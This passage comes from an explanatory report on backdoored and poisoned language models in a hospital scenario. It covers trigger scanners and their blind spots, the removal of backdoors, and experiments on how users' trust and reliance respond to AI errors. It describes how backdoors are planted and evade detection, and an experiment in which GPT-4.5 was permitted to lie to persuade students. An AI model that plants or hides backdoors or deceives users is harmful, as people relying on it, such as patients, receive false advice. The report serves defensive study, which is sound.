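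These success rates may overstate how well the agent would do for the hospital. The agent had ten guesses, and none of the 14 behaviours was a single false fact, which an agent would find only if it happened to ask about the right medicine. Every model in the benchmark had been altered, so the results don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag an unaltered one. But Haiku 4.5 was a small model even at the time of the study, and a stronger agent might do better.

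Human auditors have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite two exercises from 2025. In one, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. In the other, auditors who could only talk to the models couldn't identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

### Scanning the model for a trigger

Some researchers have tried to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner developed at Microsoft. The scanner needs the model's files, but no clean copy of the model and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

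The scanner relies on their finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write freely, using 510 different settings for how the software picks words. The resulting texts often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in these texts, places each one before a few harmless questions, and measures three effects:

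- Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it processes a later one. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the question pay unusually little attention to the trigger.
- Entropy is the model's uncertainty about the next token, or −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. A trigger usually lowers the entropy, because the model switches to a planted response.
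- Divergence is how improbable the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate string is present.

The scanner combines the three measurements into one score and keeps the ten best candidates. If any of them changes the model's answers by more than a set amount, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored. It doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because fragments often activate the backdoor.

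Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat one fixed sentence (88%), and five of six that made it write insecure computer code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 21% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none on so few models (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05).

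The 88% may not apply to other backdoors either. The researchers made 39 of the 41 models, using the same trigger and planted sentence, so they mostly tested how well the scanner finds one backdoor in different models. They also ran two earlier scanners on four of the model families. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the planted output, detected 77% of the backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 83% for the new scanner. ICLScan detected 42%, even though the researchers had given it the planted output.

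This scanner would probably miss a trigger that changed only the painkiller dose. It tests candidate triggers on 24 simple general questions, whose answers would stay the same even if it had found the right trigger. An auditor could substitute questions about medicines, but Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test that. The scanner isn't designed to detect a false dose that needs no trigger, although the model might still leak the text used to plant it.

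Further tests suggest that other kinds of backdoors are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to a theme and a tone instead of fixed words. Only one of 512 short texts that the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor. A scanner that depends on leaked examples is of little use if the model rarely leaks them, although this wasn't a full trial of Microsoft's scanner because all 512 texts came from a single setting.

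Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the auditor already knew the planted behaviour and only had to find the condition that triggered it. Their methods found the triggers in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), also from Microsoft, tested a scanner that combines several kinds of evidence on 22 models. It labelled four of the five altered models "backdoored", and the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". An auditor could therefore act on a "backdoored" label, but a "suspicious" label would not help them tell an altered model from a clean one. The scanner was developed on these same models, which usually makes results look better than they would on new ones.

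*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared a range of detection techniques. Some could flag poisoned models, but none reliably identified the backdoor itself. Searches for a backdoor tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that can make even an untampered model ignore its safety training. An auditor who finds a strange phrase that makes a model misbehave should therefore try it on a clean model before concluding that someone planted it.

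### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate scanner will produce mostly false alarms if altered models are rare. For example, if 10 of 10,000 models have been altered, a scanner that detects 90% of altered models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones would flag about 9 altered models and 200 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered models | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean models | about 200 | about 9,790 | 9,990 |

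Only 9 of the 209 alarms, or about 4%, are real. A website that deleted every flagged model would remove 22 clean ones for each altered one. Suppose a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. Running it on the 209 flagged models would leave about eight altered and four clean ones, so two-thirds of the remaining alarms would be real. Two tests that measure similar things would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second would help less.

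An alarm is much more likely to be correct when the auditor already has reason to suspect tampering. If other evidence had put the chance of tampering at 50%, the same alarm would raise it to about 98% (0.45/0.46). In the hypothetical collection, a clean result lowers the chance that a given model is altered only from 0.1% to about 0.01%.

### Screening answers in use

Some planted answers will pass every test before release, and operators can't rely on users to catch them, because users are bad at spotting errors in answers they have no way to check. Operators can instead have software check each answer before the user sees it.

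Alber and colleagues built a screen for medical answers using a knowledge graph, a database of relationships between concepts, such as which medicine treats which disease. The screen compares the relationships in an answer with those in the graph and flags answers that don't match. It caught 91.9% of harmful content (its recall) and had an F1 score of 85.7%. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team's leader works, reports that the screen ran in near-real time in a simulation.

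Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, follows from those two figures. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.803.

About one alarm in five was therefore false. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the precision as 81.3%, but with a recall of 91.9% that would make the F1 score 86.3%, which differs from the score Alber and colleagues reported.

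The hospital shouldn't expect 80% precision in daily use, because precision depends on how common harmful answers are. If they are much rarer on the wards than in the test, a larger share of the alarms will be false, as with the scanner. The screen can check only what its graph contains, so if the graph links medicines to diseases but has no doses, the screen would miss the false painkiller dose. The hospital could compare every dose in an answer with its own list of approved maximums.

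The screen examines the answer, so it works whether the falsehood came from the weights, a trigger or the standing instructions. Other methods examine the user's input for signs of a trigger. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEAT, which detects triggers for backdoors that switch off a model's safety training. BEAT joins each user's input to a harmful request that the model normally refuses, then samples several replies. If the model stops refusing, the input probably contains a trigger. BEAT needs no access to the weights, so an operator can use it on a model that another company hosts.

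Yi and colleagues report that BEAT has an average AUROC above 99.6% on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo. AUROC is the probability that BEAT scores a randomly chosen input with a trigger higher than a randomly chosen one without. However, BEAT would probably miss a trigger that changed only a dose, since there is no reason to expect such a trigger to affect refusals.

An operator with access to a model's weights can test the model with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have built probes with an AUROC above 99% on models they had deliberately backdoored, in some cases without using the trigger to train the probe. According to the paper, a probe may not work on other model families. A probe also detects a backdoor only when an input contains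 the trigger, so it can't show in advance that a model has no backdoor.

### Removing a planted answer

The simplest way for an auditor to repair a model with a planted answer is to train it further on correct examples. When Tian and Rizoiu tried this on false capitals, the models again answered correctly when asked directly, but their decisions remained unreliable. Unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing particular content, has a similar weakness because it may suppress a false dose without restoring the right one or correcting the leaflets that depend on it.

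Backdoors can also survive further training. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and others in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and one made them harder to detect.

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose Locphylax, a method for removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They first add two backdoors of their own to the suspect model and train it to process both similarly. They find that the unknown backdoor then tends to produce the same response as the new ones. They then retrain the model to answer normally when their own triggers appear, which largely removes the unknown backdoor as well.

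The table shows how often the original backdoor still worked after each treatment, averaged over three triggers. The models classified the sentiment of short texts.

| Treatment | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 94.3% | 99.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Distillation | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
| PDB (adds a defensive backdoor) | 39.9% | 18.1% | 39.0% |
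| Fine-Mixing (fine-tunes on clean examples) | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

The paper reports 95.0% for the untreated Llama, but its three results average 94.3%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at about 94–95% after Locphylax. Backdoor success varied widely by trigger, which the averages don't show. In Mistral, ordinary fine-tuning reduced one backdoor's success to 1.6% and left another at 100%. An operator who tested only the first trigger would have thought that fine-tuning worked.

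The results for Locphylax are good, but Lin and colleagues knew the original triggers and could measure how much effect they still had. An operator who has never found the trigger can't do that, and would have to trust that the method worked as well on their model as on the three in the table. The table also doesn't show whether Locphylax would remove a planted false medical claim, particularly one without a trigger.

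Two other papers might help with verification. *From Poisoned to Aware*, also presented at ICML in 2026, trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which a developer could use to test a repair. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one and eight billion parameters that switched language when they received a trigger, and looked for the parts that responded to it. These parts distinguished triggered inputs almost perfectly, but didn't necessarily control the switch. Suppressing some other internal features did stop it. A developer who disables the parts that react to a trigger should therefore check that the planted behaviour is gone.

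For a hospital with access to a clean copy, replacing the model is usually safer than repairing it. The trade publication AI News also describes discarding the model as the main option after an alarm from Microsoft's scanner. The hospital can repeat its own fine-tuning on the clean copy after checking the training examples, which may be the source of the false dose. Repair makes more sense when no clean copy exists, or when the original developer's model contains the same falsehood. Even then, the hospital would be relying on a model that someone had altered, and alterations the hospital didn't know about could remain after the repair.

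## Measuring how trust changes after an error that users can see

Some planted false answers will reach users despite testing, and some of those users will find out. A pharmacist may correct the parent's dose, or a nurse may notice that the answer differs from the leaflet. The parent or nurse may then stop using the model altogether, or forgive the error and go on accepting wrong doses. Researchers have measured such reactions with a fairly standard procedure, mostly using advice with accidental or staged errors.

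### The procedure

The full version takes each participant through the same steps many times:

1. The participant answers a question unaided and rates her confidence.
2. She sees the model's answer.
3. She gives a final answer and rates her confidence again.
4. The researcher gives her ground-truth feedback, which means telling her, from a source outside the model, whether its answer was correct.

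Without the first answer, nobody could tell whether a nurse whose final answer is 8 grams took the figure from the model or already believed it. If she already believed the false dose, she won't change her answer when the model repeats it, but she may become surer of it, which the confidence ratings would show.

When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate how far the advice moved her:

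weight on advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose the nurse first guesses that the painkiller's maximum daily dose is 3 grams, the model's answer is 8 grams, and she settles on 5. Her weight on advice is (5 − 3)/(8 − 3) = 0.4, so she moved 40% of the way from her guess to the model's answer. A weight of 0 means she kept her first guess, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the model's answer. If her first guess had also been 8 grams, the denominator would be zero, so researchers have to leave such cases out.

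*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used this measure in most of its experiments. It cites earlier findings that people usually move only 30–35% of the way towards someone else's estimate. People would be more accurate on average if they moved halfway, assuming the other person is equally well informed. For a language model, the ideal weight is instead close to 1 for a medicine whose dose the model has learned, and 0 for the painkiller.

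Different individual responses can also produce the same average weight. Ten nurses will average 0.4 if each moves 40% of the way to the false dose, or if four adopt it and six ignore it. Researchers therefore need to report the distribution of weights as well as the mean. For questions with a fixed set of answers, they can instead count how many of the people who first disagreed with the model switched to its answer.

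Asking participants for their own answer before they see the model's probably changes their behaviour. Someone who has just committed to a figure has a reason to stick to it, whereas a parent asking about a child's fever may have no estimate of her own and simply accept what the model says. The procedure may therefore underestimate reliance in ordinary use.

### Why agreement misleads

A simpler measure is how often users agree with the model, but it can hide a serious failure to reject wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a user accepts 85 of the correct answers and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. She agrees with the model 93% of the time, which looks sensible for a model that is right 90% of the time.

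She accepted 8 of the model's 10 wrong answers, however, so her overreliance is 80%. She rejected 5 of its 90 correct answers, so her underreliance is about 6%. If each question has only two possible answers, she gets 85 + 2 = 87 right. That is three fewer than if she had always followed the model, because five of her seven rejections were of correct answers.

How often users agree with a model is a weaker measure of overreliance when the model is more accurate. If an altered model gives the right dose for 199 medicines and the wrong dose for one painkiller, a user who accepts every answer agrees with the model only half a percentage point more often than a user who rejects the false dose.

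Overreliance is also hard to measure precisely because good models make few errors. If participants accept eight of ten wrong answers, the result is compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 44% to 97%. Researchers can insert more errors, but participants who are repeatedly told that the model was wrong will start to treat it as a bad model, unlike most users of a good one. Recruiting more people and showing each only a few errors avoids this but costs more.

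### What people report and what they do

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system but don't measure their behaviour. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured both in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through an online panel and gave each of them 21 short, fictional patient cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it, and how likely they were to act on it. They then saw whether the recommendation was correct, and gained or lost points.

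Participants trusted wrong recommendations an average of 0.77 points less than correct ones, after adjustment for other factors. Yet they accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones (16%). These counts treat 50 cases with no recorded decision as rejections. Without those cases, participants accepted 52% of wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of correct ones.

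A questionnaire alone would have suggested that participants could, on average, tell good advice from bad, but not that the difference in their trust was too small to protect them. For a nurse with average attitudes judging one of the easier cases, the researchers' statistical model estimates trust at about 4.8 for correct advice and 4.0, the middle of the scale, for wrong advice. Someone who feels lukewarm about a recommendation still has to accept or reject it, and may accept it for lack of a better idea.

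Choudhury and colleagues suggest that people may also accept doubtful advice because it sounds plausible, saves effort or is difficult to check, but they didn't test these explanations. Most of their participants were nurses, who don't normally make such diagnoses on their own, so the 50% may not apply to doses that nurses handle every day.

Behaviour in an experiment is a better guide than a questionnaire to what people would do under the same conditions, but those conditions can differ a lot from a hospital ward. A participant in an online study loses only points when she accepts a wrong diagnosis, whereas a nurse could harm a patient. The nurse would also usually have a leaflet or a colleague to consult.

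### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Before chatbots became common, researchers were already arguing about how people respond to machines' mistakes. Some described algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is better than a human, while others, who ran quite different experiments, described algorithm appreciation, a preference for advice from an algorithm.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies. In the first, 361 people used business students' application data to predict how successful the students had been. One group first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model with the true results, a second made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the true results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for the next ten students,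 and they could not mix the two.

The model outperformed people in every study. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the task on student success and 90–97% more in the task on airline passengers. Even so, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts.

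Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better than the human forecaster. Even these people chose the model significantly less often than those who had never seen it perform in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, the difference could have been due to chance. Participants who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in it and in the human, but most still bet on the human. This is another case in which confidence ratings would not have predicted people's choices.

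Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Part of this difference may arise because people are lenient towards themselves, since in four of the five studies the human was the participant. In the other study, the human was a stranger, and seeing the stranger's forecasts reduced participants' confidence in the stranger from 3.11 to 2.79. Confidence in the model fell somewhat more, from 3.30 to 2.86.

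Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference, for advice from algorithms. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then gave all of them the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. Their confidence also increased more. The pattern was the same for predictions about hit songs (0.37 against 0.21) and about whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the attraction result, and on average the academics expected people to prefer the human advice.

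These participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, which is the most important difference between the two sets of experiments. Dietvorst's control group hadn't seen any mistakes either, and Logg and colleagues point out that its members chose the algorithm more often than the human. So the results are mostly consistent. People tend to start out well disposed towards an algorithm and lose confidence once they see it make mistakes.

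The designs differ in two other ways. Logg's participants could move part of the way towards the advice, while Dietvorst's had to let the algorithm make all their forecasts or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by Dietvorst's team, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. The second difference is the human alternative to the algorithm. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between it and their own estimate, instead of a stranger's. Experienced professional forecasters also took less of the algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

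Neither team tested a language model. Dietvorst's algorithm was a formula fitted to past data, and the advice that Logg's team labelled as algorithmic was an average of other people's guesses. A chatbot user can also accept one answer and check the next, so she never faces the all-or-nothing choice that produced the strongest aversion. Her position resembles that of Logg's participants until she discovers the false dose, and then that of Dietvorst's participants, except that she has usually seen one error and no list of scores.

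### How trust falls and recovers

In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error inserted in the third answer (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025). After each answer, participants rated how reliable it was and how much they trusted the model overall.

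Trust fell immediately after the error and then recovered along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Such a curve has the form

trust = a + b ln n

where n counts the answers since the error, a is the level at the first of them, and b sets the speed of recovery. With invented values of 40 for a and 10 for b, on a scale of 100, trust would be 40 after one correct answer, 47 after two, 54 after four, 61 after eight and 68 after sixteen. Each doubling adds the same seven points, so the last gain takes eight times as many answers as the first.

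Ratings of the individual answers recovered much faster than trust in the model. Participants could apparently see that the fourth or fifth answer was fine and still trust the model less because of the third. In their comments, they expressed lasting distrust even though the model's later answers were accurate. Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may damage trust permanently. The ratings don't show permanent damage, since trust was recovering during the 17 questions after the error, and nobody measured it the next day or the next week.

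Each participant also saw one of three measures intended to repair trust: a confidence score, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and exercise some control. Recovery did not differ between them. This could mean that none of them worked, or that all of them worked equally well. The study can't distinguish these possibilities, because every participant received one of the measures. With about 23 people per measure, it could also have missed a modest difference. (Apologies and self-correction by the model are separate remedies, which this experiment didn't cover.)

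Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, gave 294 South Korean adults with experience of fund investments three rounds of written investment advice. For 194 of them, the advice in round two turned out badly, and a message told them that their fund had lost money. In that round, they rated their trust almost one point lower on a 1 to 7 scale than people whose advice stayed accurate.

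By round three, the loss had nearly gone:

| Group | Trust in round one | Trust in round three | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 4.60 | 4.88 | +0.28 |
| Error, then an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 | +0.25 |
| Error, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 | +0.18 |

Han and Ko report that trust ended above its starting level even after an error, and they discuss whether structured exposure to advice strengthens trust. But the group that saw no error gained at least as much, so the increase probably has little to do with repair. Han and Ko also report that trust recovered more when an explanation followed the error. But the explanation gave no visible advantage at the end, when the two groups were only 0.02 points apart, so a larger recovery would mean that the group with the explanation had fallen further in round two.

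Half the participants believed their adviser was a human expert, and the error reduced trust in the human and the AI by similar amounts. This result counts against Han and Ko's own claim that trust in AI is more sensitive to errors than trust between people, and it makes Dietvorst's contrast between humans and machines look less general. However, losing money in a fund is an odd test of accuracy because sound advice can also lose money, so participants may have excused both advisers.

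People can lose trust in a human adviser even after a mistake that does no harm. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and either the adviser or an AI tool corrected the mistake before the schedule was final. Participants trusted the adviser less after a visible mistake and were less willing to use the adviser again. The AI tool gained no trust for its corrections. Patients may likewise lose confidence in a nurse who passes on a false dose, even if the hospital's software catches it before it reaches them, although one simulated planning session is weak evidence for that.

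Trust doesn't always recover after an error. In Choudhury's study, the researchers split clinicians between two series of cases, A and B. Both began with four correct recommendations and two wrong ones, then mixed correct and wrong ones in different orders. In series A, average trust rose from 5.04 to 5.38 over the first four cases, dropped to 3.56 at the first wrong recommendation and ended at 3.21. In series B, it started at 4.80, dropped to 3.54 at the same point and ended at 4.32. Across all the cases, trust declined by about 0.06 points per case in series A and showed no trend in series B.

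An average of the two series would show a slow decline, although only one of them declined slowly. The researchers can't say what caused the difference, because the series contained different patients and different sequences of errors, and participants had 45 seconds per case in series B but unlimited time in series A.

The sharp drop at the fifth case may also have a different cause from the drop in the trivia study. Participants rated their trust before they learned whether the recommendation was correct, so they were reacting to something implausible in the recommendation itself, not to being told that the AI was wrong. Even so, 28 of 68 accepted it. A planted false dose that looked plausible would not cause this kind of drop until somebody checked it.

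Feedback after every case didn't clearly improve their judgement either. The gap between their trust in correct and wrong recommendations was not clearly wider towards the end of the series than at the start. In an exploratory analysis, the gap was wider among clinicians with more than ten years of experience and narrower for cases that participants found difficult. So people may be worst at spotting errors on the subjects where they most need advice.

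### Errors that come with high confidence

A planted false answer is usually worded as confidently as a correct one. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested how people respond when a system is confident and wrong. Their simulated question-answering system showed a confidence figure with each answer. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether they had won. The questions had invented premises because some participants had looked up the answers to real questions to earn more.

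For most of the 60 questions, the system was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was a useful clue, ranging from 45% to 85% for correct answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. After ten such questions, some participants saw five wrong answers in a row, all with confidence above 70%. The system then went back to normal for the remaining 45 questions.

Those five answers lowered the average bet by 1.4 cents. Five correct answers that the system gave with low confidence lowered it less. Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confidently wrong answers. The table shows the change in bets, what participants earned after the errors, and how often they correctly judged the system's answers.

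| Confidently wrong answers | Change in average bet (cents) | Earned afterwards (cents) | Judged correctly, up to question 40 | Judged correctly, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 207 | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 188 | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | −0.8 | 193 | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | −1.4 | 158 | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | −1.2 | 147 | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | −0.9 | 118 | 72% | 84% |

The effect of a single error could be due to chance. Longer runs of errors had clearer effects, but bets stopped falling after five errors. After runs of seven or nine errors, participants gradually relearned how to use the confidence figure and got better again at judging which answers were right. But they hardly raised their bets, which cost them money.

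Participants bet on their own verdict, which could be that the system was wrong, so someone convinced that an answer was false should have bet the full 10 cents. A smaller bet therefore shows that the participant was less sure whether to believe the system. That uncertainty is related to distrust but isn't the same, although the paper treats the bets as a measure of trust in the AI.

Bets in Dhuliawala's study hardly recovered over dozens of questions, while trust in the trivia study began to recover at once. This may be partly because the trivia model was accurate after its error, whereas Dhuliawala's system kept getting 30% of its answers wrong, and each new mistake may have reminded participants of the earlier ones. Dhuliawala's participants had also seen several confident errors in a row, instead of one, and had lost money on them.

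In a further experiment, the system answered questions on trivia and mathematics, and made its confident errors in only one of the two subjects. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. Participants distinguished between the subjects, but more than half of the effect carried over. This is a limited form of what Lee and See called functional specificity, in which users trust some parts of a system more than others. However, the experiment labelled each question by subject, whereas a user who discovers a false painkiller dose has no label to help her work out whether the model is unreliable on painkillers, medicines or everything.

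### From a single error to a planted one

The four studies that tracked trust over several answers used quite different sources of advice:

| Study | Source of the advice | Errors | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martell and colleagues | A language model's answers | One, in the third of 20 answers | Ratings |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Recommendations drafted with GPT-4 | 11 in 21 cases | Ratings, acceptance or rejection |
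| Han and Ko | Scripted advice, labelled human or AI | One, in the second of three rounds | Ratings |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Randomly generated answers and confidence figures | Up to nine in a row, plus ordinary errors | Bets |

Only the trivia and clinician studies used text from a language model, and the researchers chose where the errors appeared. GPT-4 is also long out of date, but this matters less here than in a test of the model's abilities, because readers react to the words on the screen. People trusted all four sources of advice less after a visible error, so the same is probably true of chatbots. The speed of recovery varies too much to predict how long a particular assistant's users would stay wary.

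None of these experiments kept one answer permanently wrong. In the trivia study, the model never repeated its mistake. In Dhuliawala's test with two subjects, the affected subject went back to normal after the errors, so participants who regained confidence in it were right to.

With an altered model, the same recovery in trust would be a mistake. Suppose a nurse catches the false painkiller dose and then gets a month of correct answers about other medicines. If her trust recovers as it did in the trivia study, it will match the model's general accuracy, but the model will still be wrong about the painkiller. She may remember not to ask it for that dose, but may not think of the error when she has the model write a leaflet for a cold remedy that contains the same painkiller.

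Distrust that spreads to other subjects is harder to assess. It leads the user to ignore good advice if the error was accidental, but it is reasonable if somebody tampered with the model, and she can't tell which happened from a single wrong dose.

A researcher could test this by repeating one question at intervals throughout an experiment, with the model always getting it wrong but answering the many other questions correctly. Participants would get feedback every time. The researcher would calculate overreliance separately for the repeated question, for related tasks such as the leaflet, and for everything else. If people learn where the model is wrong, they should stop following it on the repeated question and the related tasks but keep accepting its other answers. If they only lower their general trust, they should become more cautious about all its answers and then relax again.

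Ordinary users would get less evidence than those participants. Most people ask for a painkiller's maximum dose only once, so those who discover that the answer was false have good reason to treat it as a slip. A thousand users could each dismiss the same false dose this way, and the operator can see the pattern only if users report the error and somebody compares the reports. Many users will never discover the error, which is why researchers also run experiments that withhold feedback.

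## Measuring reliance when users cannot see the errors

A parent who measures out the false painkiller dose may never learn that it was wrong. Researchers can put people in a similar position by giving them bad advice without telling them whether it was correct. When Jones and colleagues withheld this feedback, people followed an assistant that had always been wrong about as readily as one that had always been right.

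### Five conversations with a bad adviser

Their first experiment did include feedback. The researchers recruited 140 psychology undergraduates and analyzed the data from 123, excluding the rest mainly for failing attention checks. The students answered 30 questions with two possible answers each, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. One question asked whether the water in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone takes a rock out of a canoe and puts it in the pool. The correct answer is that it goes down. The students got 49% of the questions right, about the same as guessing.

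Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for up to five minutes a question. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and permitted it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with one group, half the time with another and never with a third. After each conversation, the students answered the question again and then saw the correct answer.

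The fifth conversation measured how much the students relied on the assistant. It was about a question they had been unsure of, and the assistant always argued against their first answer. About half of those first answers were wrong, so the assistant's final advice was correct about half the time in every group, even when it had been wrong four times before. This kept the accuracy of the final advice about the same across groups while the assistant's earlier record differed.

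The assistant persuaded 95% of the students when it had always been right, 80% when it had been right half the time, and 61% when it had always been wrong. Some students would have switched answers anyway, because their average confidence in their first answers was only 21%. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this at about 40%, which they get by subtracting the average confidence from 1 and halving the result, (1 − 0.21)/2. Feedback made a large difference, but even after four proven errors in a row, the assistant persuaded more students than this estimate would explain.

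The students' caution also depended on how sure they were. When the always-wrong assistant disagreed with them on the first four questions, which they had answered confidently, its success rate fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. It rose to 61% on the final question, where they had no firm opinion. A nurse who has learned to doubt a model about common medicines might still follow it on a rare one.

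The second experiment repeated the procedure with 128 students and no feedback, and the assistant's record no longer mattered. Because these two experiments took place at different times, the researchers ran a third, in which they randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. They also made persuasion harder by choosing as the final question the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. About half of these students had no conversation and saw only a hint that named an answer without giving a reason.

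The table shows how often students adopted the assistant's answer to the final question.

| Experiment | Feedback | Average confidence in first answer | Assistant always right before | Assistant always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | Yes | 21% | 95% | 61% |
| 2, conversation | No | 23% | 90% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | Yes | 95% | 67% | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | 95% | 38% | 48% |
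| 3, hint only | Yes | 95% | 25% | 6% |
| 3, hint only | No | 95% | 19% | 16% |

In the third experiment, the always-wrong assistant did ten points better than the always-right one when there was no feedback, but this could easily be chance. With about 48 students in each group, the standard error of the difference is about ten points, so the true difference could be anything from about 30 points in favour of the always-wrong assistant to about ten points against it. A bad record therefore probably doesn't protect people much when nobody tells them about it, though it might protect them a little.

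### Why a bad record went unnoticed

People might normally judge an assistant by how often it agrees with them. The design removed this clue by having the assistant agree with each student twice and disagree twice in the first four conversations. The always-right assistant agreed with the two answers the student had got right, and the always-wrong one agreed with the two she had got wrong. Without feedback, she could not tell from the rate of agreement which assistant she had.

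Outside the laboratory, someone who knows a subject well would notice that a bad adviser kept contradicting what she knew. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have prevented participants from learning this way, so the experiments may underestimate how well people recognise a bad adviser on familiar subjects. A parent who has no idea of the right dose couldn't detect a bad adviser this way.

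The students could sometimes recognize bad arguments. In the first conversation of the second experiment, the assistant persuaded 88% of the students who disagreed with it when its answer was true and 54% when its answer was false. At the end, students also rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong somewhat more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a 1-to-7 scale). Yet they were just as likely to follow the always-wrong assistant on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant is unreliable until someone else confirms it.

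False arguments were less persuasive than true ones only among people who were already confident. The researchers combined conversations from all four experiments in which the assistant's record couldn't affect the comparison. For people who were 50% confident in their first answer, true and false arguments worked about equally well. At 90% confidence, true arguments succeeded about 17 points more often. A nurse who is certain of the right painkiller dose would therefore have some protection against a false argument. But confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

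People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no better at resisting persuasion, but those who reported on a questionnaire that they enjoy effortful thinking were slightly better. In the third experiment, the assistant persuaded people 42% of the time when it could argue its case and 17% of the time when it could only give a hint. A good record made both hints and conversations more persuasive, which suggests that students who got feedback mostly learned whether the assistant's answers were reliable, and didn't need to build a relationship with it.

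### Human advisers

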